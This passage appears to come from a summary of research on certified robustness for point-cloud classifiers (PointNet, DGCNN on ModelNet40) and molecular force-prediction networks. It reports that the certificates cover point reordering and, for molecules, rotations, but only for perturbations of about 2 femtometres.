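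They tested the method on ModelNet40 with PointNet and DGCNN, whose outputs don't depend on the order of the points. Both smoothed networks classified more than 80 percent of the objects correctly, and DGCNN kept more of its accuracy as the certified perturbation grew. The certificates cover any reordering of the points but not rotations, because neither network is invariant to rotation. An equivariant network such as the one with vector neurons could extend the certificates to rotations.

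A second test, on eight molecular datasets, covered rotations, shifts and reordering together. The network predicted the forces on a molecule's atoms. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the certified change in the forces was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's ordinary prediction error. But 2 femtometres is 0.00002 ångström, about 5,000 times less than the 0.1 ångström movement at which Bigi and colleagues expect a noticeable change in energy. The certificates cover every orientation of the molecule, but only very small errors in its atoms' positions.
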